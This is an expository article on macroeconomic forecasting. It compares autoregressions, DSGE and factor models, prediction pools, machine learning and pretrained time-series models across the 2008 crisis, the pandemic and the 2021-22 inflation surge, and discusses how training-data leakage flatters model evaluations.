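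Forecasters could not have used the NBER's dates to choose between models, because the bureau announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. The ratios for GDP, 0.76 in recessions and 1.23 in expansions, suggest that the ideal strategy is to use the factor model in recessions and the autoregression in expansions, but that requires knowing which phase the economy is in. A forecaster who used the factor model throughout would have had the overall ratio of 0.91.

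## What happened in the breaks after 2007, and could forecasters have switched models in time?

Neither simple nor richer models predicted the financial crisis, the pandemic or the inflation surge of 2021–22. Richer models improved forecasts once a break had begun, if they included the information that mattered in that break. Switching models in time was harder, and a forecaster who always chose whichever model had recently forecast best could do worse than one who never switched. Simple benchmarks became hard to beat again after 2022, most clearly for output growth.

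### The financial crisis

In October 2007 the New York Fed's research staff forecast that GDP would grow by 2.6% in 2008. It fell by 3.3%, according to the figures available in late 2011. Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, compared this error of 5.9 percentage points with the record for 1986–2006, when 70% of such forecasts came within 1.3 points of the outcome. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 points too low, whereas 70% of such forecasts had previously come within 0.7 points. Their inflation forecasts were about as accurate as before. The first estimates showed only a small fall in GDP in 2008, so some of the GDP error appeared only after revisions. Unemployment is a better test of the forecasts because its figures are barely revised after publication.

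An autoregression would have done no better. The AR(1) that McConnell and Perez Quiros fitted to data for 1953–99 implies average growth of about 3.1% a year. A forecast made with it in late 2007 would have missed 2008 growth by more than six percentage points.

Alessi, Ghysels and colleagues (2014), in *Central Bank Macroeconomic Forecasting during the Global Financial Crisis*, compared forecasts by the New York Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB). The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) for growth one year ahead was about five times as large in 2008–12 as in 2000–07 at the New York Fed, and six times at the ECB. The New York Fed's forecasts of core inflation were as accurate as before, while the ECB's MSFE for inflation doubled or tripled. The ECB forecasts an index that includes food and energy, which explains at least part of the difference.

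#### Models with and without credit spreads

Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide examined what DSGE models would have forecast at three dates, using only the data available then. Their first model was close to Smets and Wouters's. The second added financial frictions, which make borrowing more expensive when borrowers' finances weaken, and used data on the credit spread. This is the gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year Treasury bonds, and it widens when lenders fear defaults. A third version also used the average spread and federal funds rate for the quarter that had just ended, for which no GDP figure yet existed. The table compares the models' forecasts with those from the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters.

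| | Blue Chip | No spreads | Spreads | Spreads, including the latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Growth of 0.5% a quarter or more | Growth near zero in early 2008 | Slightly weaker | Weaker still, with a chance of negative growth above 25% |
| July 2008 | Weak 2008, rebound in 2009 | Much the same as Blue Chip | Slightly weaker 2008, no strong rebound | Slightly weaker 2008, no strong rebound |
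| January 2009 | Steep fall in late 2008 | Rebound | No rebound, but no steep fall either | About the same fall as Blue Chip |

All three models missed the collapse at the end of 2008 when they forecast from 2007 or July 2008. The second and third versions share the same theory, so the decisive addition in January 2009 was one more quarter of financial data. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed in mid-September, too late to have much effect on the third quarter's average spread. The model's success therefore came mostly from tracking a downturn that had already begun, as did the gains from monthly indicators in other recessions.

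The comparison also benefits from hindsight, because the crisis had already shown that credit spreads were worth including. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) call it a postmortem in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*. The benchmark was a survey rather than an autoregression, but an autoregression would have failed in the same way as the model without spreads. GDP had fallen at an annual rate of only 0.5% in the third quarter of 2008, so the AR(1) above would have forecast a return to growth of almost 2%.

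#### Other attempts to explain the failure

Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, asked how unlikely the recession looked from the end of 2007. They estimated a DSGE model on data for 1984–2007 and gave it two measures of shock size. With shocks as small as those of the Great Moderation, the estimated chance of such a fall in growth was far below 5%. With shocks measured since 1954, the outcome was near the lower edge of the 95% range. The median forecasts were similar and equally wrong, so measuring shocks over the longer period would have given a better warning of the risk without improving the central forecast.

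Marcellino, Ferrara and Mogliani (2015) tested another suspected reason that linear models failed, which is that the economy behaves differently in a crisis. Across the main economic indicators of many countries, nonlinear models did not beat linear ones on average, even during the Great Recession. They were more accurate in 40–45% of cases, and the gains were generally small. These results fit a run of unusually large shocks better than a change in how the economy responds to shocks.

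Alessi and colleagues instead looked for information that the ECB's forecasters had neglected. They regressed the ECB's errors in forecasting GDP growth on past errors and on daily financial data, such as commodity prices, corporate bond yields and stock market volatility. For forecasts one year ahead, the regressions explained 45% of the variation in the errors on average, whereas past errors alone would be expected to explain between 0% and 26%. They concluded that simple equations with financial data could have improved the forecasts. But these figures measure fit over 2000–12, a sample of about 50 quarters dominated by one crisis, so they are weak evidence of how well anybody could have corrected the forecasts in 2007.

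Forecast errors were more persistent in the recovery, when growth kept falling short of expectations, partly because the economy's long-run growth rate had declined. Doz and colleagues estimate that this rate was about one percentage point lower in the early 2010s than in 2000. With the data available at the time, however, their model estimated it at above 3% until 2010. An autoregression estimated on several decades of data has the same problem, because its forecasts return to an average that includes the faster growth of the past.

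*Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the bank's own DSGE model was about as accurate as private forecasters after the recession. For GDP growth, the model was considerably more accurate than the median projection of the Fed's policy committee.

### How a prediction pool shifts its weights

The DSGE model with credit spreads was better in 2008, but it would have been the wrong choice for much of the previous two decades. Liberty Street Economics' *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015) compares the models with and without spreads from 1991 to 2011 by the probability each gave to actual output growth and inflation over the coming year. The model without spreads did better for long, financially quiet stretches, while the one with spreads did better around the end of the dot-com boom and much better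 in the Great Recession.

Marco Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Frank Schorfheide developed a dynamic prediction pool for this situation, and published it in full in 2016. It combines the two models' probability forecasts:

p(yₜ) = λₜ × p_A(yₜ) + (1 − λₜ) × p_B(yₜ)

Here p_A and p_B are the probability densities that the models with and without spreads gave to the outcome yₜ, and λₜ is the weight on the model with spreads. The weight can drift:

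λₜ = Φ(xₜ), with xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × εₜ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number x into a weight between zero and one, and ε is a random normal shock. If ρ is one, the best weight never changes. If ρ is zero, last quarter's weight doesn't help predict this quarter's. For values in between, old evidence gradually counts for less. The weights are updated as follows.

1. The computer draws thousands of candidate values of λ, spread between zero and one.
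2. Each quarter, it moves every candidate by a random amount, following the equation for x.
3. When the outcome is published, it looks up the density that each model had given to it.
4. It multiplies the importance of each candidate by λ × p_A + (1 − λ) × p_B, so candidates that favour the more successful model count for more.
5. It redraws the candidates in proportion to their importance. Their average is the new weight.

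Suppose the weight on the model with spreads does not drift and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, so the average is 0.5. If that model then gives a quarter's outcome ten times the density its rival does, the probability of each candidate weight λ becomes proportional to 1 + 9λ, and the average rises to 0.64. A second such quarter raises it to 0.72. Even an infinitely large advantage in the first quarter could have raised the average only to 0.67. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that one of the two models is true, would raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.91 after the first quarter.

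The weights adjust more slowly to a break after a long calm period. If, for 20 quarters, the model without spreads has given each outcome 1.2 times the density that the model with spreads gave it, the weight on the model with spreads falls to about 0.25. One quarter in which that model gives the outcome ten times the density the other model does raises its weight to 0.38, and a second raises it to 0.51. Letting the weights drift shortens the delay by discounting the calm years, but it makes the weights noisier when little is happening.

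Forecasts of the coming year involve a second delay. A forecast made in the third quarter of 2007 can't be scored until the third quarter of 2008, so the pool judges the models by forecasts that are a year old. Its weights still moved towards the model with spreads soon enough to keep the pool's accuracy close to that model's in the Great Recession. According to Liberty Street Economics, the weights for the third quarter of 2008 used no later data. There is less evidence that the method works in general, because the 1991–2011 test contains only two turbulent episodes, and the financial trouble of 2007–08 built up over more than a year. A pool has little chance of adjusting in time to a shock that arrives in one month.

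### The pandemic

The pandemic was that kind of shock. As first published, US GDP fell by 9.5% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by 7.4% in the third. The AR(1) from 1953–99, applied to the second-quarter figure, gives a forecast for the third of

0.50 + 0.34 × (−9.5) = −2.7%

The autoregression missed by 10 percentage points, while a constant forecast of average growth, 0.76%, missed by 6.6. The autoregression did worse because it relies on momentum, which is useful in ordinary recessions. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) knew in August that businesses were reopening. Their median forecast was an annual rate of about 19%, or 4.5% for the quarter, which missed by 2.9 points.

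#### Why a few observations distort the coefficients

The larger problem came afterwards, when economists re-estimated their models with the pandemic in the data. Ignoring the constant, the usual estimate of an AR(1) coefficient is

φ̂ = Σ yₜyₜ₋₁ / Σ y²ₜ₋₁

where y is growth measured from its average. Take 200 ordinary quarters with a variance of 1 and a true φ of 0.34. The top sum is about 68 and the bottom one 200. Now add a quarter of −10, one of +7 and one of +0.5. The product of the first two is −70, which cancels the evidence of the previous 50 years:

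φ̂ = (68 − 70 + 3.5) / (200 + 100 + 49) ≈ 0.00

The forecaster would conclude that growth has no momentum. The estimated variance of the shocks also roughly doubles, from 0.88 to 1.73, which makes forecast ranges about 40% wider in every later quarter, even calm ones.

Extreme values distort a vector autoregression (VAR) in the same way, but they affect more coefficients. Each extreme value is first the outcome in its own variable's equation, then a predictor in every equation for as many periods as the model has lags. The coefficients linking unemployment to output, for example, then reflect lockdowns and temporary layoffs.

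Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri (2022), in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020*, proposed to keep the extreme months and give them less influence. In their monthly VAR, the shocks are multiplied by a scale sₜ. It equals one until February 2020, takes a separately estimated value in each of the next three months, and then shrinks back towards one at a constant rate:

sₜ = 1 + (s_May − 1) × ρʲ

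where j is the number of months since May 2020. Estimating the VAR then amounts to dividing each month's data by its scale. In the quarterly example, scales of 10, 7 and 3.5 for the three added quarters reduce their contributions to the top sum from −66.5 to about −1, and φ̂ is 0.32.

Dropping the extreme months would also protect the coefficients, and Lenza and Primiceri accept doing so when the goal is to estimate them. They object to it for forecasting, because a model estimated without the pandemic months greatly understates uncertainty during the pandemic. With a volatility scale that fades, forecasts made in mid-2020 have very wide ranges, which narrow over the following months.

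Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, defended the simpler remedy. They kept the design of their 2015 VAR, which has 11 monthly and quarterly series, and only excluded a few crisis months from the estimation. The VAR forecast badly in the second quarter of 2020 but was about as accurate as the survey's median from then on. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Schorfheide and Song show that a VAR with its old coefficients gives reasonable central forecasts after the shock, while Lenza and Primiceri are mostly concerned with the forecast ranges.

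Doz and colleagues met the same difficulty in a model designed to handle changes in volatility. When they included the pandemic without any adjustment, it became the only high-volatility episode, and most earlier recessions disappeared from the model's estimates. They then tried two alternatives, estimating the parameters on data from 1970 to 2019 and freezing them, or dropping 2020 and 2021 from the sample. Both gave very similar results for later years.

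### The inflation surge

The inflation of 2021–22 was a slower break. The simplest rule, that next year's inflation will equal this year's, failed at the start and end of the episode. Each December, Fed policymakers publish projections for the coming year and estimates for the year just ending. The table compares their median projection for consumer spending prices with two forecasts that use only those current-year estimates. One is the simplest rule. The other is a textbook Phillips curve based on the 1960–83 relationship, which adds half a point for each point of unemployment below 6%. The outcome is the estimate policymakers published a year later. Figures are in percent.

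| Year forecast | Fed policymakers | Same as this year | Phillips curve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| RMSFE, 2021–25 (points) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | |

Policymakers and the rule had almost the same root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) over the five years, and both missed the start of the surge. But the rule was nearly exact for 2022, when policymakers expected inflation to fall by itself, and far too high for 2023, when inflation did fall.

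The Phillips curve's forecasts were worse than the rule's in every year except 2025. Unemployment was still 6.7% at the end of 2020, which pointed to lower inflation just before inflation soared, and 3.7% at the end of 2022, which pointed to higher inflation just before it fell. With the flatter relationship of 1984–99, the forecasts would have been close to the rule's. In 2023 Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found that most of the early surge came from energy, food and shortages of particular goods, while the tight labour market contributed little at first and more later. Unemployment was therefore the wrong predictor for the early surge, whatever its coefficient.

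A forecast that separates trend from noise would also have reacted slowly if its weights came from the calm years. If inflation jumps from 2% to 6% and stays there, a forecast with Stock and Watson's weights for 2004 rises to 2.6% after one quarter and only 3.9% after a year. With their weights for the 1970s, it would reach 5% after one quarter.

Over 2021–25, the University of Michigan's household survey predicted inflation somewhat better than repeating the previous year's rise in the consumer price index, with an RMSFE of 2.2 points against 2.9. The survey's median expectation for price rises over the next year was 2.5% in December 2020, 4.8% in December 2021 and 4.4% in December 2022. Over the following 12 months, consumer prices rose by 7.0%, 6.5% and 3.4% respectively. Respondents moved part of the way towards the new rate, which limited their errors as inflation rose and fell.

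The ECB's record follows the same pattern. Its December projections of the next year's average inflation missed by 1.6 percentage points for 2021, 5.2 for 2022 and 0.9 for 2023. Repeating the latest twelve-month rate, published for November, would have missed by 2.9, 3.5 and 4.7 points. As Alessi and colleagues describe, the ECB's forecasters take the path of oil prices from futures markets, so a jump in energy prices that traders did not expect causes an error in the inflation forecast.

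Bernanke also reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting for the bank in 2024. Its forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and outside forecasters in Britain. He thought unusually large errors were probably unavoidable, given the shocks, and recommended that the bank publish alternative scenarios along with its central forecast.

#### After inflation fell

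In 2024 and 2025, Fed policymakers and the simple rule both missed by half a point or less. Policymakers were closer by 0.4 points in 2024 and 0.1 in 2025. The ECB missed by 0.3 points in 2024 and was almost exact in 2025, while repeating the latest rate was almost exact in both years. This resembles the Great Moderation, when forecast errors were small and the methods were about equally accurate, but two years are too few to show more than a resemblance.

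Policymakers estimated long-run output growth at 1.8% throughout, and for three years in a row that constant was a more accurate forecast than their projections.

| Year | Policymakers' projection | Constant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Many private forecasters expected a recession in 2023, too. They had reason to worry, since the Fed had raised interest rates quickly and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds had fallen below short-term rates in 2022, as it had before most earlier recessions. But growth continued, and their pessimism made their 2023 forecasts about 1.3 points less accurate than the constant. A forecaster who had switched to a recession model then would have lost a similar amount of accuracy.

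### Could a forecaster have switched in time?

The value of switching depends on the delay and on how much less accurate the richer model is in calm years. In the earlier example of 100 quarters, the autoregression's MSFE was 4 in expansions and 40 in recessions, and the richer model's was 4.2 and 24. Here the ten recession quarters are split into two recessions of five. The second column raises the richer model's MSFE in expansions to 6, which is close to the loss that Siliverstovs and Wochner found for year-ahead GDP forecasts. The calculations assume that a forecaster who switches late is equally late in switching back and, for the average of the two forecasts, that the correlation between their errors is 0.8.

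| Strategy | MSFE, small cost in calm years | MSFE, large cost in calm years |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression throughout | 7.60 | 7.60 |
| Richer model throughout | 6.18 | 7.80 |
| Equal average of the two | 6.16 | 6.85 |
| Switch two quarters late | 6.65 | 6.72 |
| Switch four quarters late | 7.30 | 7.44 |
| Switch with no delay | 6.00 | 6.00 |

A forecaster should keep using the richer model if it is only slightly less accurate than a simple autoregression in calm years. When the gap is large, switching between the two is worthwhile, but only if the forecaster does it quickly. Someone who waited for the NBER to announce the 2007 recession would have lost most of the benefit.

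#### Fixed averages

An equal average of forecasts needs no judgement about the state of the economy. In the example, it is close to the best feasible strategy in both columns because errors that are not perfectly correlated partly cancel. The inflation surge is a small real case: an equal average of the policymakers' projection and the "same as this year" rule had an RMSFE of 1.2 points for 2022–25, against 1.5 for the policymakers and 1.4 for the rule. The policymakers' projection was too low for 2022 and the rule was too high for 2023, so averaging limited both errors. But an average never gets the full benefit of the better model in a crisis.

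#### Weights based on recent accuracy

Giving more weight to the method that has been more accurate lately works when a break lasts but fails when it reverses. A forecaster who each December chose the method with the smaller error over the past year would have used the policymakers' projection for 2022, which was three points too low. The rule had the smaller error that year, so the forecaster would have switched to it for 2023, when it was 2.8 points too high. The forecaster's RMSFE for 2022–25 would have been 2.1 points, higher than that of either method used throughout.

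Dynamic pools reduce this danger by changing the weights gradually, and they can keep a weight near one half when the evidence is mixed. In calm years the differences between the models are small, so poor weights do little harm. The risk is greatest just after a short, severe episode, when the pool has shifted weight to a model that is no longer needed.

#### Markov-switching models

A Markov-switching model also estimates the probability that the economy is in each of its regimes, which a forecaster can use as a signal to switch models. The model of Doz and colleagues has separate regimes for growth and volatility, and uses GDP and monthly data on industrial production, sales, personal income and employment. They announce a recession when its probability stays above 0.7 for three months, and the end of one when it stays below 0.3 for three months.

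This rule, applied to the data available at the time, detected the Great Recession in October 2008, two months before the NBER announced it, and the recession's end in October 2009, eleven months before the NBER announced that. The second result is more useful because the recovery was hard to see in late 2009. By October 2008 Lehman Brothers had already failed, and few people needed a model to see that the economy was in trouble.

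The three-month wait reduces false alarms. With parameters frozen in 2019, the model's recession probability rose again in February 2021, but too briefly to trigger an announcement. But the wait would be a drawback in a recession as short as that of 2020, which the NBER dates from February to April.

In forecasts of GDP growth six months ahead for 2007–19, the regime-switching model described the risk of very bad outcomes better than linear factor models did. Its score for the lowest 10% of outcomes was 16% better than an ordinary linear factor model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. The gain was only 2% on a measure that covers the whole distribution but gives more weight to the lower part. A version with switching growth but constant volatility overstated the risk about as much as the linear models understated it. These comparisons do not include an autoregression,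 so they do not show that regime switching would beat a simple benchmark in calm years.

#### A crisis model in reserve

A forecaster can also use a simple model in normal times and keep another, such as the DSGE model with credit spreads, ready for emergencies. In calm years, this adds only the work of maintaining the second model. Financial market data are available daily, well before GDP figures, and can trigger the switch. Doz and colleagues found that tighter financial conditions raise the probability of entering a recession and of staying in one, but left open whether this improves forecasts in real time. The yield signal of 2022 was a false alarm, so a forecaster who relies on such triggers has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

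Knowing which model to keep ready is harder. Credit spreads were informative in 2008, but the collapse of spring 2020 depended on infections and lockdowns, and inflation in 2021 depended on energy and shortages. A forecaster who had prepared for the previous crisis would have had the wrong model each time. Potter blamed the New York Fed's errors above all on the complacency that came with the Great Moderation. The staff had recognised the risk of a financial crisis from mid-2007 but did not connect it fully to output and jobs until 2008. Scenarios and wider ranges are more realistic preparations for an unfamiliar kind of break than a better central forecast.

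## Do machine learning and pretrained models change the answer?

Machine learning and pretrained models have changed the answer only a little. Several forecast US data better than a simple autoregression between 2007 and 2019, but most lost that lead after 2021. In studies that report when the gains occurred, most came during recessions and financial stress. On US data from January 2025 to June 2026, which are too recent to be in the newest models' training data, Google's pretrained model was no more accurate than classical methods.

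### The first claims

Machine learning methods estimate the shape of a relationship from the data, whereas factor models and vector autoregressions fit only straight lines. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment was rising, and predicts the average outcome of the group that matches today's economy.

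Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues made the strongest early claim for machine learning in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021). When they forecast US inflation for 1990–2015, a random forest with many predictors beat the random walk, the autoregression and the trend-plus-noise model with changing volatility. Those years include both the calm 1990s and the financial crisis.

In *How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2022), Philippe Goulet Coulombe and three colleagues forecast five monthly US series for 1980–2017 to see which features of the methods helped. Nonlinearity helped most, and its gains came mainly when uncertainty was high, financial markets were under stress or housing bubbles burst. This agrees with the evidence that factor models gain most in recessions.

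### Measuring how steady a gain is

A method that wins only in crises can look as good on average as one that wins a little every quarter. Goulet Coulombe, who also applied the maximum drawdown to forecasts, borrows two more measures from finance to tell them apart. The gain in quarter t is treated like the return on an investment:

rₜ = benchmark's squared error − model's squared error

The forecast Sharpe ratio divides the average gain by its standard deviation:

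Sharpe = r̄ / s

The forecast Sortino ratio divides the average gain by a measure of the losses alone:

Sortino = r̄ / s_down, with s_down = √[(1/T) × Σ min(rₜ, 0)²]

Here T is the number of quarters, and min(rₜ, 0) is zero whenever the model beats the benchmark. Suppose two models have these gains over five quarters.

| | Gains in the five quarters | Average | Sharpe | Sortino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
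| Steady model | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 4.5 |
| Crisis model | 3, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Both models reduce the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by the same amount, but the crisis model loses to the benchmark in four quarters out of five. If its gain in the one good quarter were 5 instead of 3, its Sortino ratio would triple to 1.3. Its Sharpe ratio would rise only to 0.24, because unusually large gains count as risk in the Sharpe ratio.

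When a model's gains are uncorrelated across quarters, its Sharpe ratio multiplied by √T equals the Diebold–Mariano statistic, apart from the sign. The Sharpe ratio therefore adds little to an ordinary significance test. The Sortino ratio adds more because its denominator counts only the model's losses. It can be erratic in short samples, though, since the denominator is close to zero if the model happened to lose in only a few quarters.

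### Machine learning forecasts since 2007

Goulet Coulombe forecast US consumer price inflation, GDP growth, unemployment and housing starts one, two and four quarters ahead. The benchmark was an AR(4), and every statistical model used an expanding window that began in 1961. The test left out 2020. The rivals included the following methods:

- A factor model, which adds four factors to the AR(4).
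- Kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves and shrinks them towards zero.
- Hybrid boosting, which adds small decision trees and linear corrections one at a time, each aimed at the errors that remain.
- An ordinary neural network, and a "hemisphere" network for inflation. The hemisphere network has separate parts for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, the output gap and commodity prices, so it is a flexible version of the Phillips curve.
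- TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial data tables. It takes the whole table of past predictors and outcomes as its input and produces a forecast in one pass, without estimating any coefficients.
- The median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF).

The table shows each method's RMSFE (not MSFE) one quarter ahead, divided by the AR(4)'s.

| | GDP growth, 2007–19 | GDP growth, 2022–25 | Unemployment, 2007–19 | Unemployment, 2022–25 | Inflation, 2007–19 | Inflation, 2021–25 |
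|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.89 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Hybrid boosting | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Hemisphere network | | | | | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| TabPFN | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
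| SPF | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 1.59 |

Before the pandemic, most of the methods beat the AR(4) for GDP growth and unemployment, but the gains for next-quarter GDP growth were not statistically significant (no Diebold–Mariano statistic exceeded 1.56). Hardly any method beat the AR(4) for housing starts.

Methods with similar average gains differed greatly in steadiness. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the neural network and the survey had MSFEs 21% and 19% below the AR(4)'s, but their Sortino ratios were 1.09 and 1.80. For unemployment four quarters ahead, the random forest and the neural network reduced the MSFE by 20% and 18%, with Sortino ratios of 4.8 and 0.5. TabPFN did best on that task, with a reduction of 48% and a ratio of 6.1.

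After 2021 most of these leads disappeared. One quarter ahead, TabPFN was the only method in the table that still beat the AR(4) for unemployment, and none beat it for GDP growth. Goulet Coulombe says only the hemisphere network kept a gain on inflation, but in the published figures kernel ridge regression kept one too. Kernel ridge's RMSFE was 6% below the AR(4)'s one quarter ahead, 30% below at two quarters and 24% below at four, while the hemisphere network's was 24% above at four quarters. Kernel ridge had been the worst of these methods for unemployment, so a forecaster in 2021 would have had no strong reason to choose it for inflation. Its lead could also be luck, because there are only 17 quarters of inflation forecasts.

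The benchmark explains part of the failure. The AR(4)'s data included the 1970s, so it forecast persistent inflation, which was right in 2021. Those older data had made autoregressions worse in the 1990s. The survey's respondents expected inflation to fall back, and their forecasts had the largest drawdown of the eleven methods in the inflation test. Goulet Coulombe concludes that the survey is generally hard to beat because it rarely fails badly, but this describes the years before the pandemic better than the inflation surge.

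Nearly every method beat the AR(4) in year-ahead forecasts of GDP growth for 2022–25, but the likely cause is again the benchmark, since an AR(4) forecast for early 2022 started from the collapse and rebound of 2020. TabPFN's MSFE was 71% lower than the AR(4)'s, but its gain was only 21% in absolute errors, which give less weight to a few big misses.

Goulet Coulombe's results for 2007–19 combine the financial crisis with a decade of steady growth, so they do not show how the models performed in calm years alone. The "edge ratio", which compares a method with its best rival in each quarter, offers a clue. The factor model was only as accurate as the AR(4) for next-quarter GDP growth, but it had one of the highest edge ratios, so it beat its rivals rarely but by a lot.

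Some methods also make good point forecasts but forecast the range of outcomes badly. Goulet Coulombe averaged results across five US variables, two horizons and two test periods. BART, a method that sums many small decision trees, had an RMSFE 10.6% below the autoregression's, close to the hemisphere network's 11.8%. On a probability score, the hemisphere network was 17% better than an autoregression with changing volatility, but BART was 48% worse because it sometimes gave the actual outcome a very low probability.

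### How a pretrained model forecasts

An economist normally estimates a separate autoregression for each series. Since about 2024, technology companies have offered time-series foundation models. Guerron explained in *Chronos-2* (2026), a presentation published by the European Central Bank, that the developer trains one network on a very large collection of series, and the user then applies it to a new series without further fitting. The network does not have to estimate its coefficients from the short history of the target series, the step that makes large models forecast worse than simple ones in calm years. The network's forecasts do depend on the new series resembling some of those it was trained on.

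TimesFM-3, which Google released on August 31, 2026, is a recent example with about 330 million parameters. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, describe how it produces a forecast:

1. It rescales the series, so that GDP and an interest rate have similar numerical ranges.
2. It cuts the series into blocks of 32 consecutive observations and turns each block into a list of numbers. Twenty years of monthly data fill about eight blocks.
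3. Twenty layers of the network compare the blocks with one another and decide which parts of the past matter for the forecast.
4. For every future month it gives nine values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the likely outcomes. The middle value is the central forecast.

Developers usually train such a network by hiding the end of a series, letting the network forecast it and adjusting the parameters to reduce a "pinball" loss. For percentile τ, forecast q and outcome y, the loss is

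τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 when the outcome is one point above the forecast and 0.1 when it is one point below. The forecast with the lowest average loss is then the value that outcomes exceed 10% of the time.

TimesFM-3 was trained on more than a trillion observations, including Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series. Economic series are only a small fraction of such collections, so what a network learns from them may not carry over to inflation or employment.

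### Two leaks that flatter these models

In a pseudo-out-of-sample test, an autoregression for 2008 uses only data up to that date. A pretrained network can't be limited this way, because its parameters reflect all its training data, including any from after 2008. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) distinguishes two resulting leaks.

The first is that the network may have seen the outcomes. If its training data include US unemployment up to 2023, its "forecast" for 2009 may partly reproduce data it was trained on. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) separates this from a milder problem, in which the network has seen the earlier part of a series but not the months it has to forecast. In that case the series is still not new to the network. Shchur and colleagues rely on developers to report what they trained on, because nobody has a dependable way to detect such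 leaks from outside.

Overlap between test and training data is widespread. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Marcel Meyer and others of 401 datasets used to test 22 foundation models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

Data revisions are the second source of leakage. A network trained on today's figures has learned from numbers that nobody had when the forecast would have been made. Revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate, which is larger than most of the differences between forecasting methods.

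Both leaks are likely to exaggerate gains more in crises than in calm years. A recession has a distinctive path that a network could remember, and data revisions tend to be large when the economy turns. A claim that a pretrained model did especially well in 2008 therefore needs more scrutiny than a similar claim about 2005.

Language models such as ChatGPT have the same problem. According to Carriero and colleagues, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the St. Louis Fed found in 2024 that a language model forecast inflation better than the SPF at most horizons. Goulet Coulombe cites a 2025 San Francisco Fed study that found evidence of look-ahead bias in such forecasts. TabPFN avoids the first leak because its training tables are all artificial.

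### MACROCAST, a model trained without leaks

Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST to rule out both leaks. It has only a million parameters and reads a series one month at a time, updating a compact memory H as each observation x arrives:

Hₜ = A(xₜ) × Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ) × xₜ

The matrices A and B depend on the latest observation, so the network can keep or discard its memory in response to new data. H can carry information from any earlier month, whereas an autoregression uses a fixed number of past values. The researchers preferred this design to one that reads observations in blocks, because blocks can blur the timing of a turning point.

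The network first learned from about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden jumps and outliers. It was then adapted to the economy separately for every month in the test, using the US data as published in that month. Factor models, Bayesian vector autoregressions (VARs) and simple autoregressions were estimated on those data and used to generate 1,200 artificial histories of the economy. Reshuffling blocks of the published data produced 900 more. The network then trained on these histories for about nine minutes.

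The test covers 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out January to June 2020. The researchers compared every forecast with the figure published about six months after the month being forecast. The next table gives the median RMSFE relative to an AR(1). Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 are large pretrained models from Amazon and Salesforce, respectively.

| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
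|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon, and for 86% of series one month ahead. Its gains were small, with a median MSFE gain of about 6% at one month and 1% at a year. But it was rarely much worse than the AR(1) for any series, which improves its Sortino ratio. The Bayesian VAR beat the AR(1) for 53% of series at one month and only 17% at twelve months.

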